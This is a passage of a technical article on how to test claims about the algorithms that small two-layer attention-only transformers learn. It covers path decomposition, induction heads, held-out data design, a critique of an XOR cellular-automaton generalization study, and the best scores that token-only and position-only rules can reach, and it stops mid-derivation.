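# Testing claims about learned algorithms in small attention-only transformers

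## Two-layer attention-only transformers and why claims are tested on them

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits or other symbols) and, at every position, scores each token that might come next. Today's large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until its predictions are good. Because nobody writes the procedure that turns tokens into scores, anyone who wants to know it has to work backwards from the trained weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this.

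Attempts to explain what a large model has learned yield only partial explanations. Some researchers therefore study transformers small enough that a person can hope to explain everything in them. These models have two layers, each with a few units called attention heads, and no feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, is the part of a standard transformer layer that applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. A transformer without any is called attention-only. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out the mathematics of such models and found in them a mechanism called induction, which is still the standard example. They trained their models on ordinary text. Recent studies more often use an artificial task for which anyone can compute the correct answer, such as copying a string, sorting a list or looking up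 a label.

Researchers who study a small attention-only transformer typically conclude that it has learned a particular algorithm. This claim can be wrong even when the model performs perfectly. Small models are useful because researchers can check claims about them far more completely than claims about large models.

### From tokens to scores

Let the vocabulary hold $N$ tokens and let the input be $t_1, \dots, t_n$, where each $t_i$ is a column of $N$ numbers, all zero except for a single 1 that marks which token stands at position $i$. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In many models a second vector $p_i$, which depends only on the position, joins it:

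$$x_i^{(0)} = W_E\, t_i + p_i$$

This is the start of the residual stream at position $i$, a running vector to which every later component adds its output.

Attention heads do all the moving of information between positions. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. At position $i$ it computes a score for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

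$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \qquad\qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

(Implementations also divide the score by a constant, which the weights can absorb.) The weights $A_{ij}$ form the head's attention pattern. When $A_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that position $i$ attends to position $j$. The head then adds a weighted average to the residual stream at $i$:

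$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The heads in each layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. The second layer repeats the operation on the updated streams, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector at each position into $N$ output scores, the logits. The model predicts the token with the highest logit.

The four matrices of a head enter these formulas only as two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues put them between the embedding and unembedding matrices, which gives two tables of size $N \times N$:

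$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

The left-hand table shows the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The entry in row *a*, column *b* is the score that a position with token *a* gives to a position with token *b*. The right-hand table shows the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. The entry in row *c*, column *b* is the amount by which attention to *b* raises the logit of *c*. If the large entries of the OV table lie on its diagonal, the head copies the tokens it attends to.

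Position aside, a one-layer attention-only model consists of these tables, one pair per head, plus the table $W_U W_E$ for the current token's direct effect on the next. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK table pairs "keep" with "in" or "at", the OV table pairs "keep" with "mind" or "bay", and no table covers all three words together. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

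### Twenty-five paths through two layers

Each layer adds its heads' outputs to its input and passes on the sum. In a two-layer model with four heads per layer, the logits are therefore a product of two factors. Each factor is a sum of five terms, one for the unchanged input and one for each head. Multiplying out the product gives a sum of $5 \times 5 = 25$ terms, each corresponding to one route from an input token to the output.

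| Route | Number | Contribution to the logits at position $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through no head | 1 | $W_U W_E\, t_i$ |
| Through one head $h$ of either layer | 8 | $\sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$ |
| Through first-layer head $h$, then second-layer head $g$ | 16 | $\sum_j \sum_k A^g_{ij} A^h_{jk}\, W_U W^g_{OV} W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_k$ |

If the model adds position vectors, the same routes carry them too. Every route ends in an $N \times N$ table that a person can print and read.

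Only the attention patterns remain nonlinear. If a researcher runs the model once, records every $A$, and then holds the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. But the patterns come out of a softmax and change with the input. The second layer's patterns are harder to analyze because their scores depend on streams to which the first layer has already added. The stream at each position is by then a sum of five parts, its own embedding and four head outputs. The score between two positions multiplies one such sum by another, so each second-layer head has 25 score terms. These terms are separate from the model's 25 routes to the logits, 20 of which run through a second-layer head. Removing one first-layer head may shift the weights on all 20 of those routes.

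Two heads compose when a second-layer head uses what a first-layer head has written, which can happen in three ways. In Q-composition, the first head's output affects the query side of the score, which comes from the attending position. In K-composition, it affects the key side, which comes from the positions under comparison. In V-composition, it is part of what the second head moves, and the sixteen two-head routes represent this case. Without composition, a two-layer model amounts to a one-layer model with more heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its comparison on that equivalence. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The study compares a model with one layer and two heads of dimension 4 to a model with two layers and one head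 of dimension 8 in each. If the deeper model does better, composition may be the reason, but so may the larger heads, as the study notes.

This work stays with shallow models because deeper ones have so many paths. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translated small trained transformers into programs with roughly one variable per path. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Unlike attention-only models, these transformers have feed-forward layers. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a model with one layer of four heads became a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning cut both to the same three lines, which is encouraging, but nobody could have found those lines by reading the larger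 program.

Layer normalization also complicates the sum. In most transformers, it rescales the residual stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations. Huang and colleagues replace it with a fixed linear operation and require the replacement to preserve the model's behaviour.

### Induction on one short sequence

Take letters as tokens and the input *c a d b a*. The letter *a* has occurred before, and *d* followed it, so the induction rule predicts *d*. Two heads in successive layers are enough to carry this out. The first-layer head attends from each position to the one before it and writes the token it finds there into the stream. The second-layer head, at the final *a*, gives a high score to any position into which the first head wrote an *a*, and copies the token that stands there. Suppose a match scores 5 and everything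 else scores 0 (invented figures, but of a realistic kind):

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | a | d | b | a |
| Written by the previous-token head | c | c | a | d | b |
| Second-layer score from position 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight from position 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Position 1 has nothing before it, so the previous-token head reads position 1 itself. The second-layer head then raises the logit of *d* by 0.974 units, that of *a* by 0.013, and those of *b* and *c* by 0.007 each. This second-layer head is called an induction head.

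In the formulas, the mechanism is K-composition. With $h$ for the previous-token head and $g$ for the induction head, the score contains the term

$$t_i^\top \left( W_E^\top W^g_{QK} W^h_{OV} W_E \right) t_{j-1}$$

and the bracket is again an $N \times N$ table, which must have its large entries on the diagonal if the two tokens are to match. The route that carries the answer to the logits, by contrast, passes through the induction head alone, since what it copies is the *d* that already stood at position 3. Someone who inspected only the 25 routes to the logits would conclude that the previous-token head did nothing.

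Induction does not depend on which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested their text-trained model on sequences of random tokens, each sequence repeated three times, which were unlike anything in its training data. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a nearly complete view of the mechanism in a trained model. Their transformer has two attention-only layers with one head each, 32 tokens and 32 positions, and its task is to give the label of a query item after a list of item-label pairs. They rewrote the weight products so that rows and columns stood for tokens and positions. In the first layer, the block that relates positions to positions has its large entries just below the diagonal, so each position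 attends to the one before it. The second layer matches the query token against the token that the first head fetched, and the output matrix passes on what the second head retrieved. The weights contain little else apart from some noise from random initialization and training.

The first analysis of the 2021 text-trained model showed composition with only one previous-token head. The team later discovered that a software bug had made them compute the wrong matrix norm. The corrected figures showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head account still described the core of the mechanism, but it was incomplete.

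The claim that a model does induction is incomplete without a rule for what happens when the current token has appeared more than once before, because papers define the task differently. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the correct output as the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, with a special symbol if there is none. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a weighted average over all earlier occurrences. Both definitions give *d* on *c a d b a*, but on *a d a b a* the first gives *b* and the second is split evenly between *d* and *b*.

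### Why one layer normally fails and two succeed

At position 3 of the example, the input encodes only the token *d* and its position. It doesn't show that the preceding token was an *a*, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer that could have added this information. The final *a* can attend to the *a* at position 2, but it would retrieve *a* from there, not *d*. *InfoFlow* (2026) explains more generally that one round of attention compares each token with the sequence once, while two rounds let each token first find its relevant neighbour and then combine the results.

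Sanford and colleagues turned this into a proof that fits on a page. Imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob holds a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Bob has to name the bit $f_{i^*}$ after a single message from Alice. Since Alice does not know $i^*$, the message must have at least $k$ bits. Now write the sequence

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2\, \dots\, e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

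where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. The last token is "?", its only earlier occurrence is at $e_{i^*}$, and so the correct induction output is exactly the bit Bob wants.

Suppose a one-layer transformer solves the task. Each head's output at the last position is an average over all positions, and the terms from Alice's positions depend only on Alice's bits. Alice can add up those terms and send Bob one averaged vector per head, along with one number for the total weight. Bob then adds the terms from the remaining positions and computes the answer. With $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits per number, the message takes about $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor. It must carry at least $k$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow in proportion to the length of the input. The argument fails for two layers because the stream at $f_i$ can contain $e_i$ after the first layer, so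 Alice can no longer compute those terms alone. Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer model can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

The proof holds even if the model can apply any function to the vector at each position before and after attention. Adding a feed-forward layer after the single attention layer would therefore not help, but a different input layout would. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) shows that one attention layer can retrieve a value directly when the key and value share a position. Induction is hard for one layer because the key and value are in adjacent positions instead.

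Other tasks show the same gap. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) says that no small single layer can perform induction or recognize well-nested brackets. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that one layer needs on the order of $N^2$ bits for a step of depth-first search on a dense graph with $N$ nodes, while two layers need about $N \log N$ bits each.

These bounds describe how the required model size grows with input length, but the models under study are tiny. A one-layer model with four heads, width 32 and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 2{,}048$, which is far above the bound for an input of 20 tokens, so the theorem does not exclude a one-layer solution at that length. A researcher who claims that a task needs two layers still has to train one-layer models and show that they fail.

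Wang and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers can approximate their version of induction to any desired accuracy, with an error that does not depend on sequence length. Their first layer uses only position, and their second uses only token content. The proof does not show that training finds such weights, but the model of Muşat and colleagues came close to the same split between layers.

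### What the simplifications buy and what they cost

Leaving out the feed-forward layers makes the path expansion possible. Feed-forward layers would put a nonlinear function between the attention layers, and the product would no longer multiply out into readable tables. But they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called omitting them a major weakness of the work. According to the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attention in large models mainly routes and combines information across positions, whereas the feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts. An attention-only model therefore shows the routing but little of the feature transformation or fact retrieval.

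Induction over longer contexts shows more exactly what attention-only transformers lose. In induction of order $k$, the model matches the last $k$ tokens instead of only the last one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can represent this for every $k$, but the construction uses feed-forward layers and layer normalization. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under a technical assumption about the model, that a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer cannot represent it for $k \geq 4$. Extra heads can make up for some of this limitation. Wang and colleagues show that without feed-forward layers, the approximation error falls quickly once the number of heads exceeds the order of $k$.

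Still, two attention-only layers can do more than copy. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a two-layer model with hand-set weights that multiplies two numbers. The first layer computes the product of each digit of one number with the whole of the other, and the second layer sums these products by place value. The design needs 64-bit arithmetic on integers up to about ten billion, and training is unlikely to find it. But it is a reason not to assume that an attention-only model must be doing something simple.

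Using few heads keeps the number of paths small: 4 with one head per layer, 25 with four, and 169 with twelve. It also removes much of the redundancy found in larger models, where several heads may share a job or one may stand in for another. Some sharing can remain even with two heads, so a researcher can't assume that each head has its own job. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports on 20 small one-layer transformers with two heads, either of which would have been large enough to do the sorting alone. All 20 lost most of their accuracy when one head was removed.

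A small vocabulary makes the tables small enough to read in full. Elhage and colleagues worked with about 50,000 tokens, so a single OV table had about 2.5 billion entries, and they could only search it for large values. With 32 tokens, the table has 1,024 entries and fits on a screen. However, a vocabulary this small excludes the statistics of real language and everything a model does to exploit them.

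With a small vocabulary and short inputs, a researcher can check a claim about the model's outputs on every possible input instead of a sample. A vocabulary of ten tokens and inputs of length 5 give 100,000 sequences, which a tiny transformer can process in moments. This quickly becomes impractical for longer inputs, since length 10 already gives ten billion sequences. Also, a model trained on a large share of all possible inputs may simply have stored the answers, in which case there is no general rule to discover.

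### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a small transformer has been trained to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and a researcher says it "has learned to sort the list and check the result". The researcher could mean any of the following, or shift between them.

The model gets the task right. To test this, compare its outputs with the correct answers.

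We can test whether the model behaves like algorithm A by measuring their agreement rate, which is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output, right or wrong.

The claim that the model computes its answer by algorithm A is true only if the steps of A correspond to events inside the model. Comparing outputs cannot settle whether they do.

An algorithm's agreement with a model is different from its accuracy, because an algorithm that matches the model also reproduces its errors. For example, the one-layer model mistakenly promotes "keep … in bay", and an algorithm consisting of its QK and OV tables predicts exactly that error. A model and an algorithm can also each be right on 96% of inputs and still disagree on as many as 8%, if their errors fall on different inputs.

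It is harder to tell whether a model that behaves like A also computes by A. Sun and Toneva (2026) built a test case for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six algorithms for exactly this ten-number task. Four sort the list and check it, and two look for duplicates by counting. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each that keep its procedure but differ in architecture and weights. All 600 models score above 96%, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Sun and Toneva then compared the models' internal vectors, using a measure that is high when two sets of models are hard to tell apart. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and the counting ones. They conclude that in the usual practice of proposing an algorithm and aligning it with a network, a successful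 alignment is necessary for the claim but does not guarantee that the model works that way.

Elhage and colleagues point out that models with position vectors in the residual stream can perform induction by a second method, which they call pointer arithmetic. On *c a d b a*, a first-layer head at the final *a* could find the earlier *a* and copy its position, 2, and a second-layer head could then attend to position 3. Both methods output *d*, but pointer arithmetic doesn't use a previous-token head, and its composition runs through the query instead of the key.

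Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between behavioural interpretability, which uses input-output pairs from a finite test set, and mechanistic interpretability, which uses activations and parameters. Some current methods combine the two. Huang and colleagues start from an exact translation of the model's weights, remove parts as long as the outputs still match, and count the result a success if the remaining program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. For a model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens, this method automatically produced the two-step induction program. That agreement rate alone would support only a claim about behaviour. The evidence that the model really computes this way is that the program was derived from the model's own weights, and this evidence weakens somewhat each time the method replaces a learned matrix with a standard one because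 the outputs still match.

Which algorithm a model has learned matters when the inputs change, though it may not matter to someone who only wants predictions on familiar inputs. In the study of sorting, some of the two-layer models with one head per layer used their second layer and others did not, depending on the random starting point of training. Only the models that did not use it failed on long lists.

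## Choosing a task and deciding which inputs the model will not see

Long lists revealed a difference between sorting models trained on the same task. Whether researchers can detect such a difference depends on the task they choose and the inputs they hold out before training.

### Tasks that more than one rule fits

With an artificial task, the researcher can know the correct answer even for odd inputs that training would never produce. The researcher must take more care to ensure that several rules fit the training data but give different answers on other inputs the researcher can generate.

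A two-bit example shows how easily this happens. Let each input be $+1$ or $-1$ and let the target be the product $x_1x_2$. (This is XOR in another notation, since the product is $-1$ exactly when the inputs differ.) Leave out the point $(-1,-1)$. On the other three points at least one input is $+1$, so

$$(1-x_1)(1-x_2)=0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad x_1x_2 = x_1+x_2-1.$$

The product and the sum fit the training data equally well. At the missing point, the product is $1$ and the sum is $-3$, so they have opposite signs.

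Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, found that transformers trained on part of an input space tend towards the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, which here is the sum. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained ordinary transformers on three of the four points. Over five seeds, the models scored 100% on those three and 0% on the fourth. With a learnable mask that steered attention towards the relevant pair of bits, every run also got the fourth point right. Transformers don't always learn the lowest-degree function, though. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a transformer learned the AND of 20 bits from inputs whose last five bits were always 1. A function that ignores those five bits fits the training data and has lower degree, but the model still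 answered correctly whenever one of them was 0.

Induction has the same ambiguity, because the two definitions that give different answers on *a d a b a* agree on training sequences in which no token occurs more than twice. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used bracket strings that fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. The task should also be too hard for very crude rules to solve, which one can check by computing the highest score such rules can reach.

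### Why a random split says little

The usual way to hold out data is to set aside a random share of the inputs. On a small discrete task, inputs held out this way closely resemble those in the training set. In the earlier example of 100,000 sequences of length 5 over ten tokens, each sequence has 45 neighbours that differ from it in one token. If a random tenth of the sequences is held out, on average about 40 of these neighbours are in the training set.

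Consider *c a d b a*, where the correct answer is *d*. Changing the first token never affects the answer, and changing the fourth affects it only if the new token is *a*, so 17 of the 45 neighbours also have the answer *d*. The next most common answer, with 15, is the special symbol for "no earlier occurrence". A program that stored the training set and took a vote among the nearest entries would get this input right more often than not, without doing any induction.

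Published data sets also contain test items that closely match training items. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined bAbI, a collection of synthetic reading tests, and found that 80.2% of the test items in one task matched a training item after irrelevant sentences were removed. The problem also occurs in biology. *Refnd* (2026) found that randomly splitting peptide data gave the highest scores, which substantially overstated how well models would do on new families of peptides.

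A test question's duplicate can also appear earlier in the same input. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of facts such as "*ab = c*", each a product in a small algebraic group. The letters were reassigned for every sequence, so the model could not memorize what a letter meant. But in a sequence of 200 facts, it could answer about 90% of the questions by copying an earlier fact. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested it on sequences in which neither the final fact nor its reversed version, "*ba =*", appeared earlier. The model still scored close to 100%. During training, its accuracy on these questions stayed low and then rose abruptly. A random test set would have largely hidden this rise, because the model could answer most of the questions by copying.

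The remedy is to split by family instead of by item. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. With a single row of 0s and 1s and a neighbourhood of three cells, the rule is a table of eight entries, so there are 256 possible rules. Reversing left and right or swapping 0 and 1 turns many of these rules into one another, which groups them into 88 classes. The paper assigns whole classes to training, validation or test, giving 203, 28 and 25 rules, whereas a random split would have put mirror images in different sets.

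Kazemian and colleagues gave their two-layer models, which keep at least one feed-forward layer, the first few rows produced by an unknown rule and had the models continue them. They scored only sequences in which all eight neighbourhoods had already appeared, because otherwise some answers would have been undetermined and a wrong prediction would not have shown a fault in the model. On the test rules, the models predicted at least 99.99% of cells correctly.

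### Combinations, symbols and lengths

Other kinds of unseen input test more specific things.

| Unseen input | What correct answers show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | The model has not merely stored each input | Near-duplicates in training |
| New combination of familiar parts | The model can handle the parts with some independence | Similar combinations in training |
| New symbols, or old ones with new meanings | The procedure does not rely on a symbol's usual meaning | Untrained embeddings |
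| Longer sequences | The procedure carries on past the training length | Untrained position vectors |
| Inputs on which candidate rules disagree | Which candidate the model follows there | A rule that nobody listed |

A model with a flawless induction mechanism could still fail on new symbols or longer sequences because the embeddings its heads receive are untrained. If a token never occurs in training, its embedding stays close to its random starting value, and so does the vector for position 30 in a model trained on only 20 positions. It is better to use tokens that appeared in training in other contexts, as Elhage and colleagues did with their random sequences, or to give familiar tokens new meanings, as Todd and colleagues did. For length, one can place short training sequences at random offsets so that every position vector gets some training.

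Todd and colleagues also tested their model on kinds of algebra that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was close to 100% on groups with eight elements that they had excluded from training, but collapsed on magmas. The collapse does not indicate a defect, because a magma's multiplication table need not obey any laws and a missing product therefore cannot be deduced from the others.

### When the model is always right

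Suppose the model $M$ gives the correct answer $f(x)$ on every input of the test distribution. The agreement rate of a claimed algorithm $A$ with the model is then

$$P\big[A(x)=M(x)\big] = P\big[A(x)=f(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of $A$, which does not depend on the model. Every correct algorithm therefore scores 100%, whatever happens inside the network. Sun and Toneva built their sorting and counting models to differ internally, but training can also produce such differences. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that transformers can learn different attention patterns for generating the same balanced brackets.

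In the algebra task, a model can complete "*dp =*" with *p* because "*dp = p*" appeared earlier in the sequence, or because "*dc = c*" shows that *d* is the identity element, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged. Todd and colleagues built five sets of sequences, each containing the facts that one method needs. With 50 facts per sequence, the model scored between 97% and 100% on four of the sets and 60% on the fifth, which requires chaining facts by associativity. These scores are good evidence about which methods the model has available, but they don't establish which one it uses when an ordinary sequence permits several.

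Inputs on which a proposed algorithm gives the wrong answer are a better test of it, because a model that solved the task correctly would not make the same mistakes. In some groups, *ab* and *ba* can differ, so copying the answer from the reversed fact can be wrong. Todd and colleagues found that in more than 97% of cases, the attention head responsible for copying promoted the token it attended to, even when that token was wrong.

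Another option is to choose a task without a single right answer and compare whole probability distributions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward layers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They wrote down four candidate predictors. Two identify which training chain produced the sequence and look up its probabilities, and two estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. One predictor of each kind uses the frequencies of single states, and the other uses the frequencies of adjacent pairs of states. The predictors that rely on a stored chain give the wrong probabilities on sequences from new chains.

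The model ended up close to a stored-chain predictor when trained on few chains, and close to the predictor that estimates from adjacent pairs when trained on many. With an intermediate number, it first generalized to new chains and later reverted to stored ones, so which algorithm it had learned depended on when training stopped.

### An XOR automaton with one pattern hidden

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tried to hold out inputs whose resemblance to the training data would suggest the wrong answer. The task is a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are ones. The model has two layers with four attention heads each and includes feed-forward layers. In each run, Gray hid one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by excluding from the training loss every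 cell that forms that pattern with its neighbours.

The model still gets some information about the hidden cells. It predicts four successive rows, using its own previous prediction as input from the second row on, so a wrong guess at a hidden cell causes errors one step later in cells that do count. Gray calls this soft unrolling because the model passes on probabilities instead of rounding them to 0 or 1.

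Flipping any one bit flips an XOR. Around a hidden pattern $p$ there are three patterns at distance 1 with the opposite label, three at distance 2 with the same label, and one at distance 3 with the opposite label. Write the label of $p$ as $y(p)=\pm1$ and let a pattern at distance $d$ vote with weight $w(d)$. The total is

$$y(p)\,\big[-3w(1)+3w(2)-w(3)\big].$$

If closer patterns never get less weight than distant ones, the bracket cannot be positive, and the vote is wrong or tied. Gray proves similar results for kernel methods and decision trees. Nearest neighbours, Gaussian processes, support vector machines and random forests all scored 0% on the hidden pattern when given the three bits as input.

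The transformer did much better. Gray counts a run as a success if it gets at least 70% of the hidden cells right. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all of them with 010 or 101 hidden. Gray then trained for 220 passes with each of the other six patterns hidden, using ten seeds per pattern. Of these 60 runs, 47 succeeded, and the best reached 100%.

| Hidden pattern | Correct output | Visible patterns with as many ones | Successful runs |
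|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | none | 3 of 10 |
| 001 | 1 | 010, 100 | 10 of 10 |
| 011 | 0 | 101, 110 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 001, 010 | 10 of 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 011, 101 | 10 of 10 |
| 111 | 1 | none | 4 of 10 |

Gray concludes that the construction rules out interpolation, meaning prediction from similarity to observed examples, but the proof covers only similarity measured bit by bit. XOR depends only on the number of ones, and an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over three cells outputs that number divided by three. For a model that represents its input this way, 001 is the same as 010 and 100, and the training data included the answers for both. Abbe and colleagues had already remarked that a model which favours such symmetries need not be trained on every input of a parity function. Looking up the answer by count works for six of the eight patterns but fails for 000 and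 111, and all 13 unsuccessful runs involved one of those two.

The seven successes on 000 and 111 are therefore the best evidence in the experiment. Lookup by count cannot explain them, but the indirect signal probably can. Gray calculated that a single time step gives no information about the hidden outputs, whereas two steps determine them completely, with about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns per sample. So the training data contained the rule's missing entry, although the model never received it as a label. Ma and colleagues' models had no such signal, and they scored 0% without the mask.

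To show that the indirect signal matters, Gray compares 96.7% accuracy with soft unrolling to 63.1% without it. These figures come from a different automaton, with five-cell neighbourhoods and 8 of 32 patterns hidden, to which the impossibility proof does not apply. Two more experiments on the XOR rule would help. The first would train the model on single steps only. If it still recovers 001, it didn't need the indirect signal for that rule. The second would hide 001, 010 and 100 together, so that no visible pattern contains exactly one 1.

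Gray also fitted a polynomial to two models that scored 100%, and reports that the fit had zero error and large interaction terms. A polynomial with eight coefficients can pass through any eight values, so the exact fit is no evidence of XOR. The interaction terms confirm that the function is not additive, but that already followed from the perfect score. Gray accepts that the result supports a claim about the function and not about a unique circuit.

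The second experiment holds out a combination of operations. It chains together pairs drawn from seven operations on numbers from 0 to 63, such as AND, XOR and a shift by one bit. The model, an encoder-decoder transformer with two layers in each half, receives five numbers and has to identify both operations and write out the intermediate results. Gray trained it on 48 of the 49 possible pairs, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for every pair. Accuracy averaged 41.8%, against 4.3% for the best interpolation baseline, kernel ridge regression. Nearest neighbours and a plain feed-forward network scored 0% throughout. On the four pairs Gray examined closely, accuracy dropped by 21 to 44 percentage points when the model no longer had to write intermediate results.

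But the training data included every operation in other pairs. Another of Gray's comparisons estimates a table for each operation from the training chains and then tries all pairs. It scored at least 99.2% on the seven pairs listed, while the transformer scored between 11.6% and 73.2%. The transformer's results show partial recombination of familiar operations, so "rules they've never seen" overstates them.

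The remaining result is still useful because it shows that a small transformer can get an unlabelled case right even when bitwise similarity favours the wrong answer. It is still unknown whether an attention-only model can do this, because in Gray's account the feed-forward layers compute the XOR and attention only fetches the neighbouring bits.

### Keeping test inputs out of the analysis

Holding inputs out of training lets a researcher test the model's accuracy on data it has not seen. Testing a claim about the model's algorithm also requires inputs that the researcher has not studied, because the researcher learns from inputs too. If a researcher studies attention patterns on 100 sequences, notices two exceptions and amends the proposed algorithm to cover them, they have fitted it to those sequences.

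Choosing the best of many variants by their scores on the same inputs can make it look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a researcher tests 20 variants of an algorithm on the same 100 inputs, each variant has a true agreement rate with the model of 90%, and their errors are independent. The best of the 20 will score about 95%, and the extra five points are due to luck. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a review of data leakage in machine learning, describes the equivalent mistake in training, where a developer stops the run when the score on the test data looks good and so overestimates how well the model generalizes.

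So the held-out inputs need to be split again, by family for the same reasons as before, into one part for exploration and one for testing. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of chatbot tutors, splits its test questions this way. In each subject, it used 18 families of questions to refine the scoring and 42 others for the reported results. Kazemian and colleagues likewise used scores on the validation rules to choose which version of each model to keep, and reported results on the test rules.

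Inputs on which candidate algorithms disagree are a special case because researchers can construct them only after they have the candidates. This is not a problem if they write down what each candidate predicts before running the model on these inputs. Li and colleagues followed this order, studying attention patterns only on ordinary inputs and then predicting behaviour on the ambiguous ones.

If the claim fails and the researcher revises it, the test inputs become exploration inputs, and the revised claim needs new test inputs. With an artificial task, these usually take a few seconds to compute. However, a researcher can run out of families of inputs. The XOR automaton has only eight patterns, and the explanation based on the number of ones came from the success rates for six of them. Those rates cannot also confirm it, so a fair test would need new training runs with different hidden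 patterns, or another rule.

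## Computing the best score of rules that use only tokens or only positions

A model that scores 60% on unseen inputs may have learned most of the intended procedure, or it may have learned a crude rule that also scores 60%. To tell which, a researcher needs to know the ceiling for crude rules, which is the highest score they can reach on the same inputs. On an artificial task, the researcher can usually find this ceiling by counting or writing a short program, without training a model.

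Tests of attention-only transformers should start with token-only and position-only rules, because attention heads can easily carry them out. A token-only rule may use which tokens occur and how often, but not where they occur. A one-layer model without position vectors is nearly limited to such rules. It can use the identity of the current token, but shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change its final output. A position-only rule chooses where to read by position alone, as a head does when its attention scores come entirely from position vectors. If a model does no better than these two kinds of rules, its score isn't evidence that it does induction or anything else that involves comparing tokens.

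### One answer for each group of inputs

Let $X$ be a random input, $Y$ its correct answer and $f(X)$ the information that a rule may use. For token-only rules, $f(X)$ is the collection of tokens with their order removed. Inputs with the same value of $f$ form a group. A rule that has only $f(X)$ to go on must treat the whole group alike, and it can do no better than to give the answer that is most often correct there. Averaging over the groups gives the ceiling:

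$$C(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P\big(Y=y \mid f(X)\big)\Big]$$

If all inputs are equally likely, one can compute the best score by grouping inputs that share the information the rule uses, counting the most common answer in each group, adding up these counts and dividing by the number of inputs. Choosing answers at random within a group doesn't help, because the expected score is then an average of the answers' shares of the group, which can't exceed the largest share. Extra information never lowers the best score, since a rule can ignore it.

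Models usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If a rule gives answer $y$ the probability $q(y \mid f(x))$, its expected loss is

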